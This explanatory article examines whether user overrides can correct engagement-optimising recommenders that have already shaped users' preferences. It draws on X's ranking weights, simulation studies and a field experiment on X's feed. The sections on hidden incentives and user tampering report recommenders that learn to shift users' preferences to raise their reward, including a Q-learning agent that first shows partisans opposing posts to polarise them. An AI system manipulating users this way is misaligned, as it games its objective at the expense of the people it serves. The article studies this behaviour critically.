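# User override when the recommender has shaped the user's preferences

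## What recommenders optimise and what a user override is

A recommender is a system that selects and orders content for each user, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on a streaming site or the films on a home screen. Most large recommenders rank by engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. People engage with a lot of content they do not value, and a common remedy is to let them overrule the system. A user override is any act that does this, from rejecting one item to switching the algorithm off. Overrides work best if the user's preferences are independent of the recommender. If months of recommendations have already changed those preferences, an override may steer the system back towards the same faulty target.

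### From predicted responses to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its feed is unusually well documented. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version and describes four stages. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts. Machine-learning models then make fifteen predictions about each candidate, including how likely the user is to like it, reply to it or repost it. Filters, some before the ranking and some after, remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The last stage mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules.

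Between the predictions and the order lies a piece of arithmetic. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w(reply) × P(reply) + w(repost) × P(repost) + w(like) × P(like) + …

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the weights X released in 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the models give post A a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like. Its score on those three terms is 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.33. Post B has a 0.2% chance of a reply, 5% of a repost and 30% of a like, so it scores about 0.23 and ranks below A. The weights X published in August 2026 are still combined in a weighted sum, but the reply weight is only 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.21, so B ranks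 higher even though the user and the posts haven't changed.

Li and Gao usefully distinguish the predictions, which can be more or less accurate, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of how much each response is worth. Even perfect predictions would not make that judgement right.

Engagement is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers or users want. Platforms can log a reply, but they have far less data on whether the person was glad to have seen the post. Some signals are very indirect. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), Twitter's April 2023 ranker also predicted whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. People linger over tweets that infuriate them as well as tweets that delight them, and the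 time spent doesn't distinguish the two.

### Immediate and later engagement

The score above concerns one post and the likely response to that post. Training that counts only this immediate response is called myopic training. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a whole sequence of steps. In a recommender the actions are recommendations and the reward is typically engagement, so the system learns to maximise the expected value of a sum such as

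r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is engagement now, r₁ is engagement at the next step, and γ, a number from 0 up to 1, sets the weight given to later engagement. At γ = 0 only the first term remains and the training is myopic. With γ close to 1, a video that the user half enjoys today earns credit if it leads to more viewing next week. The video might do that by introducing the user to something they would always have liked or by changing what they like, and the sum rewards both equally.

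Myopic training gives no credit for later engagement, but a recommender trained this way can still change its users as a side effect. This is a form of auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system's outputs change its own input data, here its users. The two kinds of training also overlap in practice. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) notes that platforms typically choose the weights through A/B tests, which compare versions of the system on different groups of users. If a platform chooses the version whose users keep coming back, the weights are selected for a long-run target even though each prediction looks only one step ahead.

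### When engagement misreads a fixed preference

Researchers distinguish what users say they want, their stated preferences, from what their behaviour suggests they want, their revealed preferences. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) use the terms this way in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences, and there are good reasons to do so. What people say may fail to predict what they do, or may lean toward the answer they think the questioner expects, so economists have often preferred behaviour as evidence.

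Behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. Guests at a party may empty a bowl of potato chips without quite deciding to, and a host who refills it because they seem to want more has drawn the wrong conclusion. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this example into a mathematical model in which the user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's actual ones. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform and, when the current item doesn't appeal to system 1, whether to leave.

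Four quantities drive the result. Each item that system 2 still wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes could have earned W elsewhere. After each item system 2 wants to continue with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, system 1 may keep the session going, with probability p at each step, for an average of p/(1 − p) further items. Those extra items bring system 2 nothing and cost it W each. The authors call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the user visits at all, expected session length T and expected utility U are therefore

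T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness increases the first and reduces the second. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the values are as follows.

| Moreishness p | Expected session (items) | Expected utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column. Engagement doubles while the benefit to the user falls to zero, and slightly more moreishness makes the user quit "cold turkey". If p stays at zero and the content improves instead, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the session again lasts ten items on average, but the user's utility is 10. The platform cannot distinguish the two cases from session length alone. Moreishness need not be harmful. Where more gripping content is also more valuable to system 2, engagement and utility can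 rise together for a while before they diverge.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that is trying to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes only from the platform misreading its users, not from the pursuit of advertising revenue. They also assume that the user's preferences are fixed. In formal models of addiction, past consumption changes how much a person gets from later consumption, but Kleinberg and colleagues leave this effect out.

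### What Twitter users said they wanted

The audit by Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking by engagement serves stated preferences on a real platform. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected two lists of tweets for each. One list held the first ten tweets the algorithmic feed would have shown, and the other was a chronological feed of the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one when they used Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in the preprint of the same title that on average 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both lists, so the comparison depends on the remaining seven or eight.

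Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the ratings). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the side that the reader or the author opposed, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the platform.

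These preference effects are small, and the overall one favours the algorithm. Engagement predicted what this group wanted from Twitter in general tolerably well, but was a poor predictor of what it wanted from political content. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users at large, which limits how far the figures generalise. A more important complication for this subject is that recommendations influence whom people follow, as Milli and colleagues point out, so the algorithm may have shaped even the chronological feed. It could also have shaped the participants' answers. The audit compared feeds at one point in time and could not detect whether earlier use of Twitter had changed what anyone wanted.

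A more recent study, using a different measure, found a wider gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds' posts. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's stated values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the ranking promoted had a weak negative correlation with the user's stated values, at −0.150. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

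Replies may explain part of this. Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well and, among Democrats, ran slightly against their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply in order to argue. The 2023 weights counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. Their engagement data are thin (961 labelled events from 149 people), and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. It also fits poorly with Li and Gao, who class replies as thoughtful responses because writing one takes effort. People evidently put effort into responding to posts they don't approve of, so it is hard to repair the proxy just by picking a better kind of engagement.

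### When engagement changes the preference

So far the user has wanted one thing and done another. Suppose someone joins a video service for cooking lessons, and the recommender finds that clips of people quarrelling hold their attention and serves more of them. In one case, the user watches the quarrels, regrets the evening and still wants cooking lessons, so the recommender has misread them. In the other, the user comes to want the quarrels, looks forward to them and would say so in a survey. Stated and revealed preferences now agree, so an audit like Milli's would find no gap between them.

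The second version involves a preference shift, a change in what a user wants. If the recommender caused the shift, the result is a shaped preference, which the user would not have, or would hold less strongly, without the recommender's influence. The unshaped preference is what the same user would have wanted without that influence. The two faults can occur together, and both can lengthen sessions, so engagement data alone may not be enough to tell them apart. Some evidence suggests that a recommender's influence can last. X's algorithmic feed may shift political opinions in ways that persist after users return to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026).

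### The kinds of override

The smallest override rejects a single item, usually through a button such as "See less often". A broader one filters items by topic or trait. Film sites offer genre toggles, and Kim and colleagues describe research systems with sliders for news topics. They also describe Gobo, a tool that let people filter several social feeds by traits such as rudeness or seriousness.

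Users can also state a request in words. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll and colleagues start from the usual weighted score and add one term:

new score = old score + w(control) × fit with the request

A language model rates how well items suit a request such as "Never recommend me war movies", and a smaller model learns to approximate those ratings quickly enough for live use. The old score stays in the formula, so the request is weighed against predicted engagement, and whoever sets w(control) decides how much the request counts.

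A user can go further and switch to a different algorithm or a chronological feed. Bekavac and Mayer explain that the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union to offer at least one feed there that does not use a profile of the user. Finally, a user can leave the platform, for the evening or permanently. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, quitting cold turkey is an override of this kind, and system 2 makes the decision.

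### The objection

The objection to relying on such acts has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The recommender optimises engagement, which is a proxy for what users value.
2. In optimising engagement, the recommender changes what users want.
3. A user override expresses what the user wants at the time of the override.
4. Therefore the override carries the influence of the proxy that it should correct.

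The conclusion follows only if premise 2 means that the user's preferences change toward whatever raises engagement, and that this change affects the wants the user relies on when overriding. If the user's tastes drifted for reasons unrelated to engagement, the override would differ from their earlier wishes but would not reflect the proxy. The conclusion can also hold to different degrees, since the proxy may influence an override slightly or determine almost all of it.

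Someone who accepts the whole argument can still agree that overrides help against misreading. In the worked example above, a user facing content with p = 0.8 stays for nine items on average and gains 1. A stop button that system 2 could always press in time would end the session after five items and raise the gain to 5. Similarly, a Twitter user who keeps replying to political tweets can use an override to tell the recommender that they would rather not see them. In both cases the user's own preference is intact, and the override lets them act on it even though their behaviour hid it from the recommender.

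The dispute is about preference shift. For example, a user who came for cooking lessons but now wants to watch people argue may type a request for more arguments, which will match the engagement log.

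## How training for engagement can change what users want

The second premise of the objection is that a recommender changes what users want when it optimises for engagement. Researchers first explored how this could happen in small simulations, published between 2019 and 2021, with rules they wrote for both the recommender and its users. In some of these simulations, training rewards the recommender for changing what users want, while in others the change happens without being rewarded.

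### Better predictions or more predictable users

A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning more about its users or by making recommendations that make them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the second effect. They distinguish a change in who uses the service, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, from a change in what a given person clicks on. Both changes can make the average user more predictable, but the system shapes preferences only when it changes the person.

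Such shifts are sometimes welcome. Drivers who heed a good collision alarm avoid the crashes it predicts, which changes the alarm's data in the way its designers wanted. But the designers of a news recommender wanted to make accurate predictions about their existing readers, not to change them.

Krueger and colleagues use three terms to describe when a learning system will improve its score in an unwanted way. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* if a system with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. A system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

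Suppose that clips of people quarrelling make a user's viewing next month easier to predict. The recommender then has an incentive to show them, whatever the training method. Myopic training may hide this incentive, and a different method could reveal it without any change to the score. Even then, the system might not act on the incentive if the link between today's clip and next month's accuracy is too hard to learn.

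Hiding an incentive is a weaker measure than forbidding the behaviour, since a recommender may still change people by accident. Krueger and colleagues still often prefer it, because a system that had to keep preferences fixed would also work against changes that people make for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument.

### A test for hidden incentives

It is hard to tell whether training has revealed an incentive to a large system, because the system may fail to pursue one through lack of data or chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed "unit tests", tasks so simple that a system will almost certainly pursue any incentive that training reveals.

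In the first, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers and is scored by squared error. Both numbers average 0, so 0 is the best guess for each. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the model's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5. In that case, the first number is exactly 0, so a guess of 0 has no error.

If you guess c for a number with mean 0 and variance v, the expected squared error is v + c². With σ² = 1, the two strategies compare as follows.

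Always guess 0 and 0: 1 + 1 = 2

Always guess 0 and just over 0.5: 0 + (1 + 0.25) = 1.25

The biased strategy is better over time, but each biased guess adds 0.25 to the current error and brings no benefit until the next step. Gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting a model to reduce its current error, therefore keeps the second guess near 0, and the model passes the test. In a recommender, the equivalent of the biased guess would be a recommendation that suits the user slightly less well today but makes them easier to predict tomorrow.

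Krueger and colleagues then trained the same model with population-based training, a method that runs many copies in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learns myopically, but a copy whose second guess has drifted above 0.5 has a lower error at the comparison, so the method duplicates it. Models trained this way often failed the test, particularly in large populations with short intervals between comparisons.

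Only the training procedure had changed, not the measure of performance. This matters for the A/B tests platforms use to choose ranking weights. A test that gives each version its own group of users for several weeks gives a version time to benefit from changes in that group. The parallel is loose, because an A/B test usually compares a few versions and the failures were most common in populations of hundreds or more.

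Setting the discount factor γ to zero doesn't always hide the incentive either. In the second unit test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so a myopic agent should always defect. With γ at zero, Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action from experience, still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs.

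The agent can learn to cooperate because of a correlation in its own data. An agent that rarely changes its move usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −½. Cooperation therefore has a higher average reward, even though the benefit comes from the previous round's move. Krueger and colleagues got this result only with specially chosen starting conditions; otherwise the agent always learned to defect. Still, the result shows one way that long-run effects can enter training that is meant to ignore them. In a formal model of changing rewards, discussed under "Earlier, present, later or unshaped preferences", short horizons also do not remove all influence.

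### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article to see what the same training would do to a recommender. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Showing a user a type of article always increases their interest in it, which imitates the finding that people more readily believe claims they have seen before. Users also become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interests them.

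The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran it 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without, using 20 copies of the network in each run and selecting on accuracy. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The user population usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

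User interests also shifted under ordinary training, because the simulation's rules made that unavoidable. At the same accuracy, interests shifted more under population-based training than under ordinary training, but only once accuracy passed about 60%. Below that level, they shifted less. The results also depended on user loyalty changing faster than user interests, so the simulation shows that the effect can occur but doesn't estimate its size.

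Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates several copies of the model through several copies of the environment. If one copy accepts a worse result now to change its environment, it has moved on before the benefit arrives. The next copy gets the benefit and scores better when the copies are compared. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training, although some small populations with very short intervals still showed it up to 20% of the time.

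Rotating recommenders between copies of the environment failed in the news simulation. The copies began with identical users, but different recommendations made the users drift apart, so the best prediction in one copy was no longer the best in another. Rotation made learning harder for the ordinarily trained recommenders and did little to reduce the shift in users under population-based training. Real groups of users differ from the start, so a platform that tried rotation would probably have the same problem.

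### User tampering

The recommenders in the news simulation learned only to predict clicks, and any pressure toward longer-term engagement came from selecting between them. Reinforcement learning with a high discount factor (γ) trains a recommender directly for longer-term engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a causal chain in which recommendations affect preferences, preferences affect later clicks, and clicks supply the reward. If some preferences yield more clicks than others, the recommender can increase its reward by producing those preferences in users.

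"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" defines a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it would sometimes recommend something different after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. A programmer can easily make this comparison in a simulation by turning that effect off, but a platform can't turn it off for its users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Crucially, each post from the opposing side multiplies a partisan user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took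 this idea from studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, and they describe their version as greatly simplified.

Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks by first changing what the user wants. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts would get the strong-left user's recommender 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, those get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the user's left-wing click rate to the ceiling of 0.75. The remaining 23 left-wing posts then get 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. A myopic recommender would not begin this way, because showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks at the time.

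Q-learning with γ at 0.999 found a policy of this kind. In roughly the first quarter of the session, the recommender showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their type. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, despite the low click rate, and in the second half it returned to left-wing posts. For right-wing users, it did the same with left and right swapped. The same three phases appeared for four new users that the recommender had not been trained on. The centrist user got content that matched their initial preferences, as expected, because the polarisation rule applies only to partisans.

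Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with the source that has done best. It earned similar rewards, and they find it worrying that training still kept converging on tampering. But the simple policy also polarised partisan users, though by accident, because ten random posts include three or four from the opposing side on average. It is therefore unclear how much reward a harmless policy could earn.

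The study used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Large recommenders need neural networks, which lack that guarantee and might never find the strategy. Other researchers have simulated a recommender that is penalized for shifting preferences, a remedy discussed under "Ways to keep an override independent of the recommender".

### Drift without an incentive

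A recommender can change what users want even if it has no incentive to. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user who has an interest score for every item. The chance of a click rises with the score, from 27% at −1 to 50% at 0 and 73% at 1. For many items, clicking a recommendation raises the item's score by a small amount δ, and ignoring it lowers the score by the same amount.

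At a score of 1, the expected change is 0.73δ − 0.27δ, or 0.46δ upwards. At −1, it is 0.46δ downwards. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to grow stronger. Jiang and colleagues prove that under fairly weak conditions of this kind, interest in an item that the recommender keeps showing will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it started, an outcome they call degeneracy.

They then compared five recommenders, each choosing five items out of 100 for 5,000 steps. Interests drifted under all five, most slowly when the recommender chose at random. Drift was faster under two standard algorithms that divide their recommendations between known favourites and less tested items, and faster still under a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests. It was fastest under a recommender that always picked the items whose scores could change most quickly, a strategy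 that also maximised clicks over the long run. In this model, better knowledge of what users want made drift faster.

The objection depends on users' interests drifting toward whatever raises engagement. Random recommendation did not cause this drift, and the user's interests moved slowly both up and down. Under the other four methods, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. A recommender that follows clicks can therefore shift what people want toward engaging content just by choosing what they see, which is all the second premise requires.

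Jiang and colleagues found that drift slows or stops if the recommender keeps exploring at random and the pool of items keeps growing, so that no item keeps coming back indefinitely. Even then, drift continued with the two recommenders that had perfect knowledge. The model covers one user and treats items as independent of each other. Jiang and colleagues point out that testing it on real people would require a way to measure interests, which nobody can observe directly.

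Control theorists, who study how to steer systems that respond to their own outputs, have recently modelled the same loop. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a particularly simple version. Each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it a little:

new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × stance of the recommended content

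The recommender shows content with stance 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content with stance 0 to everyone else, because in this model people engage with what they agree with. If α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 are at about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten recommendations. The recommender only matches the user's current opinion at each step, without looking ahead.

If some recommendations are drawn at random from the whole range of opinions, users' opinions stay away from the extremes and engagement falls. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that enrages them, as the replies on X suggest, so agreement alone does not fully explain engagement.

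Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, consider a recommender that plans over an unlimited horizon for users who also influence one another. Its objective rewards engagement. It also penalises polarisation, forceful recommendations, and any departure from the opinions at which users would settle without the recommender, which are close to what this subject calls unshaped preferences. If each weight is the same for all users and topics, the following condition is enough to keep opinions stable:

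w(departure) + w(polarisation) > w(engagement)² / (4 × w(force))

If the two weights on the left add up to 1 and the weight on force is also 1, any engagement weight below 2 satisfies the condition. When the engagement weight is too large, opinions can grow without limit even under the optimal policy, and in some cases no optimal policy exists. The result gives designers a definite limit on the engagement weight, but the model assumes the platform knows every user's opinions and the whole social network. Mariano and Frasca say a platform would in practice have to estimate these from sparse and noisy data.

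### What production recommenders train for

Researchers built all these models with users whom recommendations can change. The models therefore show what training could exploit or set off, but not what deployed systems do to people. The early simulations were also tiny compared with any commercial service. Looking at how companies train their recommenders is a first step toward judging how far the models apply.

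Most large recommenders still learn mainly from immediate responses. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe the usual approach as one-step supervised models, which learn from logged examples to predict the next response. They call reinforcement learning at web scale scarce, and a year later De Pasquale and colleagues still considered it largely experimental. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) explains some of the reluctance to use it by noting that the algorithms are brittle, need a great deal of data and depend on accurate simulators. Rawat's clearest public example of a deployed system is a policy at YouTube that did not run the whole recommender.

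Some live tests of reinforcement-learning recommenders have been very large. In late 2024, Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested one on 20% of the users of its short-video feed. The system aimed at the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, a gain the paper equates with millions of additional active users. Kuaishou also gave 5% of the traffic on its two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users, to a single model that generates its selections and uses reinforcement learning to fit them to user preferences. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) says the model matched the platform's existing multi-stage system.

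Some recommenders trained with reinforcement learning have a short horizon. Ben Ayed and colleagues, who work at the image-sharing site Pinterest, trained theirs to maximise predicted responses over one session. They used a simulator in which the company's existing one-step model stood in for the user. The simulated user's general interests stay fixed throughout the session, so the training can't reward the recommender for changing a user's tastes to get more responses next month. In a live test on a video platform, the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%. One session can still be long enough to change what users want, since the recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans needed only 30 recommendations.

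Recommenders can also be trained for a long horizon without reinforcement learning. Pinterest now trains its rankers on what users do later as well as on their first response, as Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They considered reinforcement learning too hard to deploy across products with different goals. Their supervised model predicts a discounted sum of rewards much like the one that reinforcement learning maximises. If a user opens a pin (an image on Pinterest) and then saves or downloads others in the same session, the first pin gets part of the credit. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier Pinterest experiment that used a longer span, training on whether people came back to saved pins within a week.

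| Source | Training method | Behaviour that earns credit | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ayed and colleagues | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | Responses during one session | A video-streaming platform |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | Reinforcement learning | A viewer's long-run dealings with a creator | 20% of users on Kuaishou's short-video feed |
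| Wang and colleagues | Supervised learning | Saves, downloads and similar actions later in the session | Pinterest's home feed, related pins, search and notifications |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Supervised learning | Return visits to saved pins, the same day or within seven days | Pinterest's related pins, about 12 million users per group |

Engineers also introduce longer horizons through their choices, doing by hand the selection that population-based training does automatically. Wang and colleagues chose their training signals partly by checking which ones predicted that occasional users would become regular ones over the following two weeks. When they first added a penalty for pins that people open and abandon within a second, the home feed's figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were drifting away. The team changed the threshold for those users,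 retuned the weights and ran another month-long test.

One of Pinterest's training rewards is for engagement with new interests. The system groups a user's past activity into clusters of interests and looks for pins that resemble none of them. If the user engages with such a pin, that example counts double in training. Wang and colleagues introduced this because they believe people stay on Pinterest longer when they find new uses for it, and the share of weekly users with two or more uses rose by 0.18%. Much of this may be welcome discovery, as when someone who came for recipes finds they enjoy garden design, but the reward is the same whether the user discovered the taste or Pinterest created it.

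## Experiments on whether feeds change real users, and whether switching off reverses it

Researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups' averages, because nobody can observe the same person over the same months both with and without a recommender. If the groups are large, any sizeable difference at the end is probably due to the feeds. Most of these experiments measured political opinions or time spent, and very few measured whether people's tastes in content had changed. Their evidence on preference shift is therefore partly indirect, but unlike the simulations, they involve real people.

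### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological feed, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used that choice to run two experiments at once. Without X's cooperation, they recruited Americans who used the platform at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% were on the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The surveys before and after this period were both completed by 4,965 people.

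Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, about half stayed on it and the others switched the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, about half kept it and the others switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues estimated each effect by comparing people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed.

Switching on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also moved an index of attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). The attitude index combined questions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching off reduced engagement by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations and had an estimated effect of 0.017 on attitudes, but neither result was statistically significant.

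The raw averages at the end of the seven weeks were as follows.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
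| Negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks with the algorithm, people who had switched it on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. People who switched it off kept roughly the same opinions. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm changed opinions fairly early and the change lasted. But switching was randomized only within each starting group, and people had chosen their original feed themselves, so the similarity between the second and third columns could also reflect those choices.

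The experiment was large enough to detect a full reversal. The switching-off half was three times the size of the other half, and its P value of 0.453 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the attitude index. A full reversal would have been about −0.12, well outside that range, but the experiment could easily have missed a small reversal of 0.02.

### The accounts people follow

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. If a user follows an account that the algorithm recommended, that account's posts also appear in the chronological feed, so the user keeps seeing them after switching the algorithm off.

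Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each feed. Posts on the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear on the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3%.

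The researchers also collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased how much they followed conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly affect how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching it off did not significantly change whom people followed.

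At the end of the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues looked again at the participants' chronological feeds, which is the most useful measurement for studying overrides. For people who had switched the algorithm on, this was the feed they would have seen on switching back. Conservative accounts made up roughly 24% of its posts, compared with 15% in the group that had stayed chronological throughout. The interval for this 9-point difference is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 percentage points, because few people ran the extension at the end. The researchers found no such difference between the groups before the experiment.

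Milli and colleagues had warned that Twitter's algorithm might have influenced even the chronological feed in their audit. The X experiment provides causal evidence that this happens. Someone who returns to a chronological feed no longer has their posts ranked, but they still follow the accounts that the ranking helped them choose.

### How far the X result reaches

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off. The claim that its effect on opinions persists therefore combines findings from two different groups of people. Opinions moved among those who switched it on and did not move back among those who switched it off. Only the comparison of later chronological feeds follows the same people from exposure to the algorithm to what they would see without it, and it measures the content of their feeds, not their opinions. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science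 Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), says it is unknown whether the effect lasts, grows or fades in the long term.

The people in the two halves of the experiment also differed. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, more often college-educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each half to resemble the other on these traits and found the same asymmetry. They acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. If people who avoid algorithms are unusually easy for them to influence, switching the algorithm on would have a smaller effect on the other 76%, and switching it off would have less to reverse.

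Compliance was mostly self-reported. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Where the browser extension let the researchers check, the figure was 89%. Imperfect compliance tends to shrink the estimated effects, but estimates adjusted for it were very similar, so it is a smaller concern than the difference between the users.

Party identification and affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) did not change in either direction. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to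 compare subgroups reliably.

The objection to user overrides holds only if preferences move towards whatever raises engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the political shift in this experiment was a by-product of the algorithm promoting highly engaging content, which happened to be conservative at that time and place. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The experiment compared X's whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't separate the two explanations.

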